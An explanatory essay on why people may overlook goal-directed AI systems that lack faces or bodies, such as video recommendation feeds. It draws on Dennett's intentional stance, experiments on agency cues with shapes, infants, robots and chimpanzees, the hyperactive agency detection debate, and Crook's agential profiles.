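# Why people may fail to notice goal-pursuing AI systems that have no face or body

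## What is a goal-pursuing system that nobody sees as an agent?

People usually recognise an agent, something that acts in pursuit of goals, by signs typical of living things: a face, limbs, movement that starts by itself, a reaction when someone comes near. Many computer systems work steadily towards an outcome but show few or none of these signs. Psychology matters as much as engineering in finding out whether people overlook such systems, and whether this changes which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) they fear.

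A video feed makes the problem concrete. Kuaishou is a Chinese short-video platform with 400 million daily users. Someone who opens it sees a video, then another video, then another. She does not see how the platform's recommendation model, OneRec, came to pick them. The OneRec Team (2025), in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, describe a training scheme built on playing time. Software sorts each viewer's past videos into groups of similar length, since anyone spends longer on a ten-minute video than on a ten-second one. When she watches something new, the software compares it with its own group:

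score = (past videos in the group that she watched no longer than this one) ÷ (all past videos in the group)

If a viewer watches a clip for longer than she watched nine in ten clips of that length, the clip scores about 0.9. Within each batch of data, the top quarter of scores count as +1. A video the viewer marked "dislike" counts as −1, and nearly everything else counts as 0. The model is repeatedly trained on fresh data, which makes it more likely to recommend the +1 videos in similar circumstances and less likely to recommend the −1 videos.

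In live trials, viewers still saw a list of videos, but the new version raised the time they spent in the app by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite, compared with the previous version. According to the first *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), a change of 0.1% already counts as statistically significant on the platform.

Some terms will help. An optimizer is a process or system that changes things so as to raise or lower some measured quantity, and that quantity is its objective. In Kuaishou's case the optimizer is the training process and the objective is the playing-time score. (Strictly, the objective is not time in the app. The team chose playing time because every video yields a measurement of it and because it tracks time in the app closely.)

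A system is goal-directed if it reliably brings about the same outcome in varied circumstances, whether or not it feels or intends anything. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, contrast a robot vacuum cleaner with a speck of dust in a draught. Both might follow the same path across a room, but the vacuum maps the room, checks the dust level and switches itself on and off accordingly, while the speck goes wherever the air carries it. Their own definition of goal-directedness goes beyond behaviour, requiring that the system have goals, or some way of valuing outcomes, and use its internal resources to achieve them. Researchers have since devised formal tests of agency, which face the problem of how far behaviour alone can show that a system is goal-directed.

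Agency attribution is an observer's judgement that something acts in pursuit of goals. Observers can fail to recognise goal-directedness that is there (under-detection) or see it where it is not (over-detection). They rely heavily on animate cues, the features typical of living agents, such as a face, limbs, gaze and self-started motion. The robot vacuum at least moves by itself, but the feed has none of these cues.

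### Four kinds of system

Training is the least visible of the systems that matter here. It repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers so that its outputs score better on an objective. Before Kuaishou's engineers rewarded OneRec for playing time, they trained it to predict the next video in a viewer's record. The objective they chose was a measure of prediction error, which was larger when the model had given less probability to the right video. An onlooker in their office could have seen only a line falling on a graph, to 3.57 for the smallest model and 3.19 for the largest. Training is a procedure, so nobody can point to a thing that is pushing the model toward the objective.

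A recommendation system chooses what to show each user, and the company that runs it sets the objective, which is very often some form of viewing time. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of a paper by YouTube's engineers, explains that they were already ranking videos by expected watch time a decade ago. More recently, Meta's finance chief, quoted by Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*, credited ranking changes with raising the time people spend on Instagram's Reels videos by over 4% in a single quarter, partly because the new model ranks whole sequences of videos instead of judging each one separately. In an experiment in *WatchLens* (2026), one group of participants got lists of videos from the same category as the one they were watching, and another group got an even mix of five categories. The lists of similar videos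 were associated with longer sessions, and total watch time was the measure that shifted most. Participants in both groups saw a list of videos, which would not have struck them as an attempt to do anything.

Some programs on financial markets trade for profit, and others carry out orders for a client. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so a program splits the order into small pieces and times each one as the market moves. Its objective, chosen by the fund or its broker, is to keep down the cost of the sale, which is roughly the gap between the price when it started and the average price it got. An onlooker sees small trades among many thousands and can't tell which ones belong together.

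Background agents are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human attention and no continuous conversation. Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, shops, buys cinema tickets and books appointments for its users. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used it in its first six weeks, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Meta三季度营收646亿美元超预期，AI投资见效，发行无投票权股票1拆2* (2026). The developer set one layer of the agent's objective by choosing what to reward when it trained the underlying model, and the user sets another by giving the agent an errand. The errand may have no numerical score, only a ticket that the agent has or hasn't bought. Chai and Railton point out that, for now, humans mostly specify the end goals of such systems, which leaves the systems free to choose sub-goals and plans. The user sees her request and, some time later, the result, but not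 the choices the agent makes in between.

### Goals without a mind

None of this requires believing that something in Kuaishou's servers is conscious or intends to keep people up at night. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of why it doesn't. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he describes three strategies, which he calls stances, that a person might use to predict a chess-playing computer's next move.

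From the physical stance, she would work out the machine's electrical state and trace the effects of each input through the circuits to the resulting move. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice, though the physical stance is the right one for explaining breakdowns, such as a computer that doesn't respond because it is unplugged. From the design stance, she would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part works as designed, as people do when they predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. But Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

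A chess player can predict a computer's moves by taking the intentional stance. She assumes that the machine has certain goals, such as checkmate, and certain information, such as the position of the pieces, and expects the move that would be most rational given both. This may be the only method she has against a good program, but it fails against a badly designed one, which will not find the best move.

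Dennett considers it misplaced to doubt whether the computer really has beliefs and desires. The player makes the same calculation and gets the same prediction whether she talks of the machine's desires or its goal specifications. She doesn't need to take a view on whether the machine is conscious. She can also change stance whenever it suits her, for example by playing against the computer in the morning and repairing it in the afternoon.

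The stances also apply to the video feed. A technician repairing a failed server needs the physical stance. An engineer who knows the scoring formula can predict much of the feed's behavior from the design stance. The viewer knows neither the hardware nor the formula, but she can take the intentional stance and reason that the feed aims to keep her watching, and that it will show her more cooking videos because they have kept her watching before. This prediction is decent and takes very little work, but it depends on attributing the right goal to the system. If she imagines that OneRec has a plan for her whole evening, she will expect too much, because its reward scores one video at a time.

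This way of describing systems may attribute goals too easily. One can say of a thermostat that it wanted the room at 65 degrees and thought that closing a switch would get it there. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a condition that would limit such talk. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single mechanical explanation covers all its food-seeking and nothing else. The goal unites the behaviour, so mentioning it tells us something. A simple thermostat has one mechanism that explains everything it does, so by this test, saying what it wants adds nothing. It is less clear whether a recommendation feed passes the test. It keeps one viewer watching with football and another with recipes, which looks like one outcome reached by many routes, but one could argue that a single scoring rule explains it all.

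People can fail to notice that a system is goal-directed only if goal-directedness is more than a way of talking. Dennett's considered view, in a passage that *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes, is that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although an observer can discern it only by adopting a predictive strategy and can confirm it only by the strategy's success. The same standard works for goals. A person misses a goal-directed system when she could have predicted what it was about to do by treating it as goal-directed, but it never occurred to her to do so.

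### Where noticing can fail

A person might fail to notice such a system in quite different ways, and it is easy to run them together.

A person might not know that the system is there, which is a failure of awareness. *How are Americans using AI*, from Brookings, gives Gallup's (2025) figures as 99% of Americans who use a product with AI in it every week and 36% who realise that these products use AI. *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (Tech Brew, 2025) notes that the products included social media feeds. The 36% figure may understate awareness, because a person can know that software picks her videos without calling it AI. In a Pew survey that Brookings also cites, 57% of American adults said that they interact with AI at least several times a week, so the results seem to depend heavily on how the question is worded.

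Or she might know about the system but not see it as pursuing a goal, which is a failure of attribution. For example, a viewer might know that an algorithm orders her feed but think of it as a sieve that lets through what she likes and holds back the rest. She is not entirely wrong, since the OneRec Team also treat the playing-time score as a measure of the user's preference. But her picture leaves out that the company judges changes to the algorithm by how long she stays, so she has no reason to expect the feed to get steadily better at keeping her there.

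Finally, she might see all of this and still not be cautious, which is a failure of alarm. The clearest candidate for this failure is a company, TikTok. In November 2026 the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches EU law by drawing users into "rabbit holes". The more a user interacts with one type of content, the Commission explained in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026), the more of it the feed recommends, even where the content concerns sadness or body image. Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of these problems, but that the company had not analysed them properly or put adequate safeguards in place. If the Commission is right, the people who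 knew the system best did not take enough care. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", and they are not final.

Viewers are a less clear case. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, describes an earlier preliminary finding against TikTok that endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode". Someone on autopilot is not being cautious, but plenty of people worry about a feed and keep using it, so their scrolling alone doesn't show that they aren't alarmed.

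### Whether anyone is missing anything

People may miss these systems. If they recognize agents by faces and movement, they will find neither in a feed or a training process, and will treat it as a list or a tool however steadily it pushes toward a goal.

The more common error may instead be seeing too much agency in machines. People may credit a program with wishes, plans or malice because it produced a few fluent sentences or made a lucky guess about what they wanted to buy. If so, a system without a face poses no special problem, because people will imagine a mind behind it anyway.

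People may also look past the system to its makers, and they may be right to. Kuaishou's engineers chose playing time as the system's goal, and they could choose a different one. Timaite and Castelle (2025) go further in *Agents without Agency* and deny that agency is a property of models at all. They hold that people ascribe agency to one another and to things in the course of social life, and that companies benefit when the public ascribes it to AI models, because blame then shifts away from the companies. On this view, a person who sees no agent in her feed, but sees a business that profits from her attention, has not overlooked anything.

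Regulators plainly noticed the objective of TikTok's recommendation algorithm, since they want the company to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president, described the algorithm as "leading users down rabbit holes", but any fine would go to TikTok.

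These accounts predict different answers from an ordinary viewer. If she has missed the goal, she should be bad at guessing how her feed will change after she lingers on a sad video. If she sees too much agency, she should expect cunning the system lacks, such as a grudge after she deletes the app for a week. If she attributes the agency to the makers, she should predict changes in her feed well and name the company when asked who is keeping her up.

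## Which cues make people see an agent?

All three accounts depend on what makes people see an agent. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, mostly by showing people, babies or apes something very simple and changing one feature of it at a time.

Researchers have tested two kinds of cues. Some are part of a thing's appearance, such as a face, eyes, limbs, or a surface like fur or skin. Others are part of its behaviour, such as starting to move without a push or responding to what someone else does. Behavioural cues also include efficiency, which means taking the available route to an outcome that requires the least effort, and equifinality, which means reaching the same outcome by different routes when conditions change. A video feed has no face or limbs, but it does respond to what its viewer does, so whether people see it as an agent depends largely on whether behaviour is enough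 by itself.

Appearance helps people see an agent. Dolan (2026), in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, describes two experiments by Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster, who used an image generator to make realistic pictures of humanoid robots with and without eyes. In the first experiment, 200 adults rated the robots on capacities such as acting with self-control and feeling fear. Robots with eyes got higher ratings for both agency and the capacity to have experiences. In the second, 100 other adults sorted pictures and words in a timed task, and the results suggested that they automatically linked eyes with words like "planful" and "emotional". Tampere University, where the work was done, takes this to mean that eyes affect people at a preconscious level. That seems a little strong, since a fast association need not be an unconscious one. Every robot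 in the pictures also had a head and a human-like body, so the experiments didn't test how people would react to something with no visible form.

### Triangles that fight

The classic evidence that behaviour can be enough to make people see an agent comes from a film about two and a half minutes long. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard and photographed them frame by frame as they moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to "write down what happened in the picture".

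Only one of the 34 women described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 saw living creatures, usually people but birds in two cases. Nineteen of them told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a girl, who hides in a room, and the loser smashes the walls in frustration.

A second group of 36 women were told to treat the shapes as people. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 of them used a word like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Heider and Simmel traced such judgements to particular movements. The small triangle and the disc seemed to be on the same side because they entered, moved and left together, and the large triangle seemed strong because it drove the small one back against a wall.

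Still, the film's makers gave it a plot, with a fight and a chase, and admitted that they could hardly describe it without such words. The experiment therefore shows that movement alone can tell a story about agents, but not that people see agents in everything that moves. Later work has widened the range of stories. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* tested 32 new videos on 66 viewers, and Torabian and Grossman (2023), in *When shapes are more than shapes*, cite it as evidence that clips of 13 to 23 seconds can convey much more than conflict.

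A moving shape can look alive even without a plot. Torabian and Grossman describe experiments in which a single shape moved across an empty background. A short line that turned to face its new direction looked more alive than one that changed course without turning. A shape that moves steadily, or changes direction only when something hits it, usually doesn't look alive. The direction shapes point can also be enough to cause over-detection. When arrows moved at random but kept pointing at a target, viewers saw a pack of hunters.

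### Babies and the shortest route

Adults may see people in triangles only because they have spent decades watching people. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra tested this idea on babies, who have had much less practice. Babies can't describe a film, so the experiments measured how long they looked at it. A baby who sees the same event repeatedly looks at it for less time on each viewing. If she then looks longer at a changed event, it probably went against her expectations.

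*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) reported the first of these experiments, and *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes the design and the work that followed. The experimenters showed babies a ball jumping over an obstacle to reach a second ball, and repeated this until the babies lost interest. They then removed the obstacle and showed two events. In one, the ball made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the second ball.

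Babies of nine and twelve months looked longer at the old jump than at the new straight path. If they had only got used to the jump, they should have looked longer at the new movement. They seem to have expected the ball to take the shortest route now that it could. In a control version, the obstacle stood behind the ball from the start, so the jump never served any purpose, and the babies did not show this pattern.

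Csibra explains the result with a scheme that has three parts: an action, the physical surroundings and an end state. The end state counts as a goal if the action is an efficient way of reaching it in those surroundings. Anyone who knows two of the parts can work out the third, and twelve-month-olds apparently do this:

- **Finding the goal.** A large ball chased a small one, took a detour around a gap too narrow for it, and never caught up on screen. When the babies later saw the small ball stop, they looked longer if the large one rolled past it than if it stopped beside it.
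- **Finding the obstacle.** A ball jumped behind a screen on its way to another ball. When the screen came away, the babies looked longer if there was nothing behind it to jump over.

The babies could do all this without attributing beliefs or wishes to the ball. Csibra thinks they start by relating actions to goals without assuming that the ball has any mental states, which is simpler than Dennett's intentional stance.

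*Goal attribution without agency cues* (Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, 1999) found that babies of nine and twelve months attributed a goal to an efficient movement even when signs of self-started motion were removed. Many psychologists had assumed that babies look for goals only in things that move by themselves. The study is about the strongest evidence available on behaviour without animate cues. However, twelve-month-olds are more willing to attribute goals to things that move by themselves, and *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) concludes that babies quickly come to expect goals mainly from such things. If so, people may begin life more open to unusual agents than they are later on.

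Other researchers have argued that babies first see goals in human beings. In experiments by Amanda Woodward, a hand repeatedly reached for one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, babies of six and nine months looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy, as if they had expected it to keep pursuing the same one. They showed no such expectation of a rod or a mechanical claw. But the rod made only one plain movement, and *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* explains the failures by missing behavioural cues. Biro and colleagues describe experiments that added such cues. Older babies attributed a goal to a wooden rod once it moved by itself and had a visible effect on the toy. Six-month-olds also needed to see it reach the toy in varied ways.

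### Replacing a hand with a ball

Adults also expect actions to be efficient, and this expectation slightly distorts what they see. McDonough, Hudson and Bach (2019), in *Cues to intention bias action perception toward the most efficient trajectory*, showed people a hand reaching for an object such as an apple. The hand vanished midway, and participants touched the screen where they had last seen it. Sometimes the hand was heading straight into an obstacle, and sometimes it arched even though nothing was in its way.

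On average, people placed the vanishing point too high when an obstacle blocked a straight reach, as if the movement had already begun to lift. They placed it lower when an arched reach had no obstacle to clear. The shifts were only about three or four pixels, but they were consistent.

The experiment had 82 participants in three groups. One group saw the hand. The second saw a ball move with the natural speed and path of a reach, which starts slowly, speeds up and slows down again. The third saw the ball move in a straight line at constant speed. The bias towards efficiency was strong with the hand and still clear with the ball that moved like a hand. There was no reliable bias with the ball at constant speed.

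So adults still have the expectation when a ball replaces the hand, at least when the ball moves like a living thing. The expectation may be weaker, because the bias was numerically smaller for the ball than for the hand, but the groups were too small to show whether the two biases were different or the same. The result for constant speed is also hard to reconcile with the experiments on babies, who tracked the goals of balls even without a hand's rhythm. But a shift of a few pixels in where an adult thinks something vanished may measure something quite different from a baby's surprise.

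### Boxes on wheels

The most systematic recent test used real machines. Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, ran five experiments with small robots that amount to a box on wheels. Each experiment had 80 participants in the United Kingdom. They watched five short videos of a robot that showed a particular cue and five of a robot that didn't, and then rated both on scales from 0 to 100 for agency, intelligence, likeness to a human and so on. The instructions called the robots "entities", so as not to suggest that they had minds. (A person was in fact steering them by remote control.)

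The table shows how the cue changed ratings of agency. The effect sizes, calculated here from the published test statistics, are in standard deviations of the difference between the two ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Cue | Robot with the cue | Comparison robot | Effect on agency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | Pushed a cube along | Stopped on touching the cube | Lowered it by 0.33 |
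| Equifinality | Always parked in the gap between the two closest boxes | Parked beside various other boxes | Raised it by 0.47 |
| Efficiency | Took the shorter path to a line | Took the longer path | Raised it by 0.26 |
| Learning | Used what the first attempt had revealed | Repeated its first attempt | Raised it by 0.65 |
| Sensitivity to context | Stayed among cubes of one colour | Wandered between colours | Not tested further |

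According to the paper's summary, any one of the cues was enough to raise attributions. The results support this for equifinality, efficiency and learning, but causality had the opposite effect. People rated the robot that kept hitting cubes higher for its effect on its surroundings (67, against 37 for the robot that stopped), but they thought the robot that stopped was more intelligent. Pohl and colleagues suggest that the robot that kept hitting cubes looked mindless. In the last experiment, people saw no reliable difference between the two robots' behaviour, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if they had.

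When a cue did work, it also changed how people rated the robot's other qualities. People rated the robot that always parked in the gap higher on learning, though it had shown no sign of having learned anything, and higher on affecting its surroundings, though neither robot had touched anything. Pohl and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which people assume that someone attractive must also be clever. Such broad effects from a little goal-like behaviour are good evidence for the view that people over-detect agents.

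In the efficiency experiment, the robot that took the shorter path scored 53 for agency, against 48 for the one that took the longer path, and about 8 points more for intelligence. But it scored only 33 for likeness to a human, against 49 for the other robot. Babies seem to rely on efficiency to identify goals, but here it made a robot seem less human. If this holds more widely, someone looking for human-like agents could overlook a very efficient one.

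Social behaviour was an unreliable cue. In a companion study, *Selfhood-attribution in a social context* (2025), Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues added a second robot and ran three more experiments with 80 people each. Impressions again spread from one quality to others, but ratings of agency rose only when one robot helped the other. They didn't rise when it turned towards the other robot as though noticing it, or when it seemed to look where the other was looking. The robot that turned towards its companion even seemed less set on a goal than one that drove on. Pohl and colleagues think people may see a trade-off between attending to others and pursuing one's own goals.

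All eight experiments call for caution because they asked every participant to rate each robot's agency, including people who would never have wondered whether a box on wheels had a goal. Heider and Simmel's first group had no such prompt. People may overlook agents because nobody prompts them to consider the question, whereas the ratings only show which of two robots seems more like an agent after such a prompt.

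### Chimpanzees and the blue cube

The strongest recent evidence that appearance is a cue comes from a study of six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo, *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* (Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues, 2026). In a touchscreen game, each chimpanzee steered an invisible player around a virtual arena and got fruit for catching a pig or a boar.

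The four competitors were two monkeys, a blue cube and a red pyramid. For each chimpanzee, one monkey and one shape could move, and the other two stayed still. In the trials that counted, the chimpanzee couldn't win. A moving competitor always reached the prey first, and a stationary one stood next to the prey, which fell over by itself. The researchers recorded whether the chimpanzee then reacted emotionally towards the competitor, usually by banging on its image and occasionally by coughing or spitting at it.

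Over 240 such trials per animal, the chimpanzees reacted significantly more often to monkeys than to shapes (p = 0.004, meaning a gap this large would be very unlikely if shape made no difference). Whether the competitor moved had no significant effect, though the p-value of 0.06 was close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Six animals are too few to conclude that movement doesn't matter, and it did have a significant effect on two of them individually.

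Frustration alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the chimpanzees lost fruit to the cubes just as they did to the monkeys. In trials where the competitor left the prey alone, they still reacted to the monkeys 24 times, but to the shapes only twice. Sometimes a chimpanzee went over to bang on a monkey before collecting the prey.

The comparison wasn't perfectly clean. The monkeys walked on their limbs while the shapes glided, so some of the difference could come from the way they moved. Rapport Munro and colleagues also point out that human beings don't treat self-started motion as enough either, if the thing moves at random. People want signs that it controls its own movement, such as going around an obstacle or choosing between targets. (This is compatible with the single shapes that look alive, because something can look alive without seeming to have a goal.)

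However, each moving shape went after one kind of prey and moved away from the other, so over 20 sessions a chimpanzee had some evidence of what the cube was after. This made little difference, while a monkey that only stood there and bobbed its head could still provoke a reaction. The chimpanzees apparently missed the goal of a shape that didn't look like an agent and saw an agent in a monkey that did almost nothing, as one would expect if they judged by appearance.

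### One object in one place

Whether something needs a body for people to see it as an agent depends on what counts as a body. If a body means a face and limbs, the evidence from humans mostly suggests that it doesn't need one. People attribute goals to triangles, balls, rods and boxes on wheels, in some cases before their first birthday. The main evidence that a face and limbs are necessary comes from chimpanzees, which may differ from humans. Eyes make robots in pictures seem more like agents, but this is compatible with either view.

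But a body could also mean a single object with an edge around it that moves through space while someone watches. Nearly every experiment here included such an object. The babies always watched a ball, a hand or a rod, and even the simplest of Pohl and colleagues' stimuli was a visible robot. These results therefore can't count against the claim that people need to see at least an object like this to recognize an agent.

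Babies who see a featureless object heading for a goal treat it as an agent. But Rapport Munro and colleagues describe an experiment in which babies stopped doing so when the same object made the same movement with a rod attached that ran out of view, presumably because something out of sight could be moving it. In software, the cause of any movement is always out of sight.

An older experiment with computers, which Pohl and colleagues recount, supports the same conclusion, even though nothing in it moved. People evaluated a computer more kindly when they typed the evaluation into that computer than when they typed it into another of the same model. This politeness to a machine looks like over-detection, but it was limited to the physical computer being evaluated.

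Responsiveness is the cue most likely to work without a face or body. Twelve-month-olds will follow the "gaze" of a non-human object if it reacts to their movements and noises, according to Csibra, and ten-month-olds will do so even with a robot. Beier and Carey (2013) argue that babies use one process when a thing responds to them directly and another when they watch two things respond to each other. On their reading of earlier work, the first process depends only on whether the thing reacts, whichever sense the reaction comes through. A feed of recommended videos also reacts directly to its viewer, but the babies could attribute the reaction to an object in front of them, while the viewer sees only the next video.

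The viewer also lacks most of the information that made the goal easy to recognize in the experiments. A baby watching the jumping ball sees the action, the obstacle and the end state on one screen within seconds. The viewer sees the action, a video appearing, but not the thousands of other videos the system could have shown her, so she can't judge whether its choice was efficient. The end state is that she is still watching, which she may well attribute to her own choice. To see equifinality, she would have to compare her feed with other people's, or compare her own feed across many evenings. People might be able to infer a goal from records of that kind, such as a log of what a program did, but the jumping-ball experiments don't test whether they can.

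## If people see agents everywhere, why would they miss some?

According to a well-known theory in the psychology of religion, people evolved to detect agents so readily that they regularly perceive them in thunder, shadows and creaking floorboards. If so, they should hardly ever miss an agent, including a video feed that pursues a goal.

*The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) traces the theory to the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie. From 1980 onwards, he argued that other humans matter so much to people that people use them as the default model for everything else. When thunder struck, for example, people inferred an angry, human-like being such as Zeus. In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett widened the idea from humans to all intentional agents, including predators and prey. Psychologists call the supposed mechanism the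 hyperactive agency detection device, or HADD. In Barrett's account, it only registers that an agent is present. People then attribute beliefs and desires to the agent using a separate ability, the one they use to work out what others are thinking.

### What a false alarm costs

The argument for such a device is that some mistakes are more dangerous than others. Suppose someone in a dark forest hears a branch break. If she ignores a real predator, she may die, but if she runs from the wind, she only wastes some energy. Over many generations, natural selection should favour people who have many false alarms but rarely miss a predator.

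Suppose that ignoring a predator costs 100, running from nothing costs 1, and p is the chance that a predator broke the branch. Then:

average cost of ignoring the noise = 100 × p

average cost of running = 1 × (1 − p)

Running is the better choice when 100p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. (This treats running from a real predator as free. If running always costs 1, the threshold is 1/100, which is almost the same.)

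Suppose predators cause 2% of the noises a person hears, and that running needlessly does her 1 unit of harm while failing to run from a predator does her 100. Out of 1,000 noises, 20 are predators and 980 are not. Always running would do her 980 units of harm, and never running would do her 2,000. So she should run every time, even though 49 out of 50 runs will be needless.

This gives her a reason to run, even if she believes it was probably the wind. HADD is the stronger claim that people actually perceive or suspect agents that aren't there. The threshold also depends entirely on how bad each mistake is. If ignoring an agent were only 5 times as bad as a false alarm, reacting would make sense only when the chance of an agent was above 1 in 6, so the argument gives no reason to expect people to be equally jumpy about everything.

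### Looking for the device

People do detect agents that aren't there. Maij and colleagues cite studies in which people reported faces in as many as 30 to 40% of images that contained only visual noise. They also cite a bargaining-game experiment in which players were more likely to think they were facing a human rather than a computer when the result was bad for them. But defenders of HADD predict more specifically that danger should make false detections more common.

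Maij and colleagues tested this in six experiments with 233 people. In four of them, participants watched moving points of light and said whether a walking person was hidden among them, either after seeing threatening pictures or while listening to horror music. In another, 31 people listened for voices in white noise while exploring a dark basement and a desert in virtual reality. The basement made them much more anxious, but it didn't make them hear more voices that weren't there.

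Threat did not increase false detections in any of the six experiments. In five of them, people tended to answer that nobody was there.

The exception was an experiment with moving shapes, in the style of Heider and Simmel. Participants saw intention in 96% of the videos meant to show it, 55% of those with random movement and 10% of those with mechanical movement. Overall they had a slight bias towards seeing intention, but it was close to zero and threatening music didn't increase it. The low figure for mechanical movement suggests that even when people over-detect agents, they don't do so indiscriminately.

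These threats were mild, and hearing horror music in a laboratory is very different from being alone in a forest at night. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) used a slightly more realistic setting in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*. They put 199 people in a foggy virtual forest with no agents in it and asked them to press a button whenever they perceived a being. Some participants expected hostile beings and others neutral ones, but the researchers could not confirm that expecting hostile beings led to more false detections. They call the experimental evidence for HADD inconclusive.

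Ford, in *HADD its day*, thinks there is no evidence for HADD. During her PhD she looked for a link between sensitivity to agents and religious belief and found none, and she describes several other researchers who had the same experience. Since null results are hard to publish, the literature may make HADD look better supported than it is.

The theory may also get the order of events wrong. *Seeking the supernatural* (Van Leeuwen and van Elk, 2019) argues that people get general religious beliefs, such as that God exists, mostly from the culture around them. Detecting an agent matters later, when someone who has learned the general idea comes to believe something personal, such as that God appeared to her last night. On this view, people tend to detect the agents they have already learned to expect.

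In 2019, Marc Andersen proposed a rival theory based on predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly guesses what is out there and corrects its guesses using evidence from the senses. When that evidence is poor, as in fog or dim light, the brain relies more on what it expected. People should therefore see agents that aren't there when they expect agents and can't see well, even if they have no general bias towards seeing them.

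Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, tested this on 74 people, who again looked for a walking person among points of light. Half of the displays contained one, but the researchers told one group that 75% did and the other group that 25% did. The group with high expectations said "yes" more readily, and the gap was widest when the display was noisiest. Noise by itself made people more inclined to say "no", which is awkward for a theory on which people fill uncertainty with agents. (Expectations had no clear effect on the 26 people who guessed the purpose of the study early on, so the effect may lie partly in how people chose to answer.)

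Szymanek and colleagues point out that expectations can also make people miss a real movement. Ford repeats an example from the psychologist Aiyana Willard, in which a bump in the night suggests a burglar at home, a bear in the Canadian wilderness and an avalanche on a snowy mountain. Few people have learned to expect an agent in a list of videos, so they may miss a system there that has no face or body.

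### A touchy alarm can still miss things

Suppose, however, that HADD exists and that people react whenever the chance of an agent exceeds 1 in 101. They could still miss a great many agents, because they need some sign to react to. Defenders of HADD compare it to a smoke alarm, which should be sensitive because a false alarm over burnt toast does less harm than a missed fire, but even a very sensitive smoke alarm won't detect carbon monoxide.

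The same numbers show why. Suppose that before she hears or sees anything, the chance that an agent is at work is 1 in 1,000, and that the sound of a breaking branch is 50 times more likely if there is an agent than if there isn't. Hearing it raises the chance to nearly 5%, so she reacts. Now suppose she gets another video instead. At that moment, a feed that is steering her would look the same to her as a fixed list of videos, so the new video is no evidence either way. The chance stays at 1 in 1,000, about a tenth of the level at which she would react.

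A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem. If she reacted to anything with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an agent, she would have to be equally suspicious of the feed and the fixed list. She probably never weighs the chances anyway, because a list of videos doesn't make people wonder what caused it the way a noise in the dark does.

Chris Fields and Michael Levin, who write about cognition in unfamiliar kinds of body, wrote in 2022 that people are very good at recognising agency in ordinary physical behaviour and in social life, but "poor at recognizing intelligence in novel guises". The philosopher Barnaby Crook uses their remark as the epigraph to an argument that this weakness harms people.

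### Crook's argument

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook lists eight properties that philosophers, biologists, psychologists and others have associated with agency. He describes an AI system by the extent to which it has each property, which he calls its agential profile, rather than asking whether it is an agent. His main example is a neural network that chooses videos on a platform like YouTube, with watch time as its objective.

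| Property | Meaning | Crook's assessment of the recommender | On his list of cues for recognising agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Has a body in an environment | Very low | Yes |
| Autonomy | Starts actions without a prompt | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinates earlier and later actions | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Goal-directedness | Reliably brings about an outcome in varied contexts | High | Yes |
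| Structural coherence | Has parts that work together | High | No |
| Learning | Changes its behaviour with experience | Fairly high | No |
| Flexibility | Adapts its behaviour to the context | Moderate to high | No |
| Reflexivity | Reflects on its own goals and reasons | Very low | No |

Recognising an agent is different from coping with it. Crook calls coping "negotiating" the agent's agency, which means continuing to achieve your own goals while you interact with it. A runner who meets a stray dog sees at once that it is an agent, and she can take another route if it growls. The dog's body and movement make it dangerous, but they also let her see the danger.

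The recommender has no body and does nothing until someone opens the app, so people get little warning that it is an agent. But it is still hard to deal with, because it learns, adapts to each viewer and pursues its objective effectively.

The table raises a problem for Crook's argument, though. The recommender is highly goal-directed, which is one of his cues for recognising agents. Learning isn't one of his cues, yet it raised ratings of agency in the experiments with boxes on wheels. People could watch the boxes' behaviour, which they can't do with the recommender. Crook probably has this in mind, since he writes of people *perceiving* that something reliably brings about an outcome. But his argument then depends less on which properties a system has than on which ones people can see through its interface.

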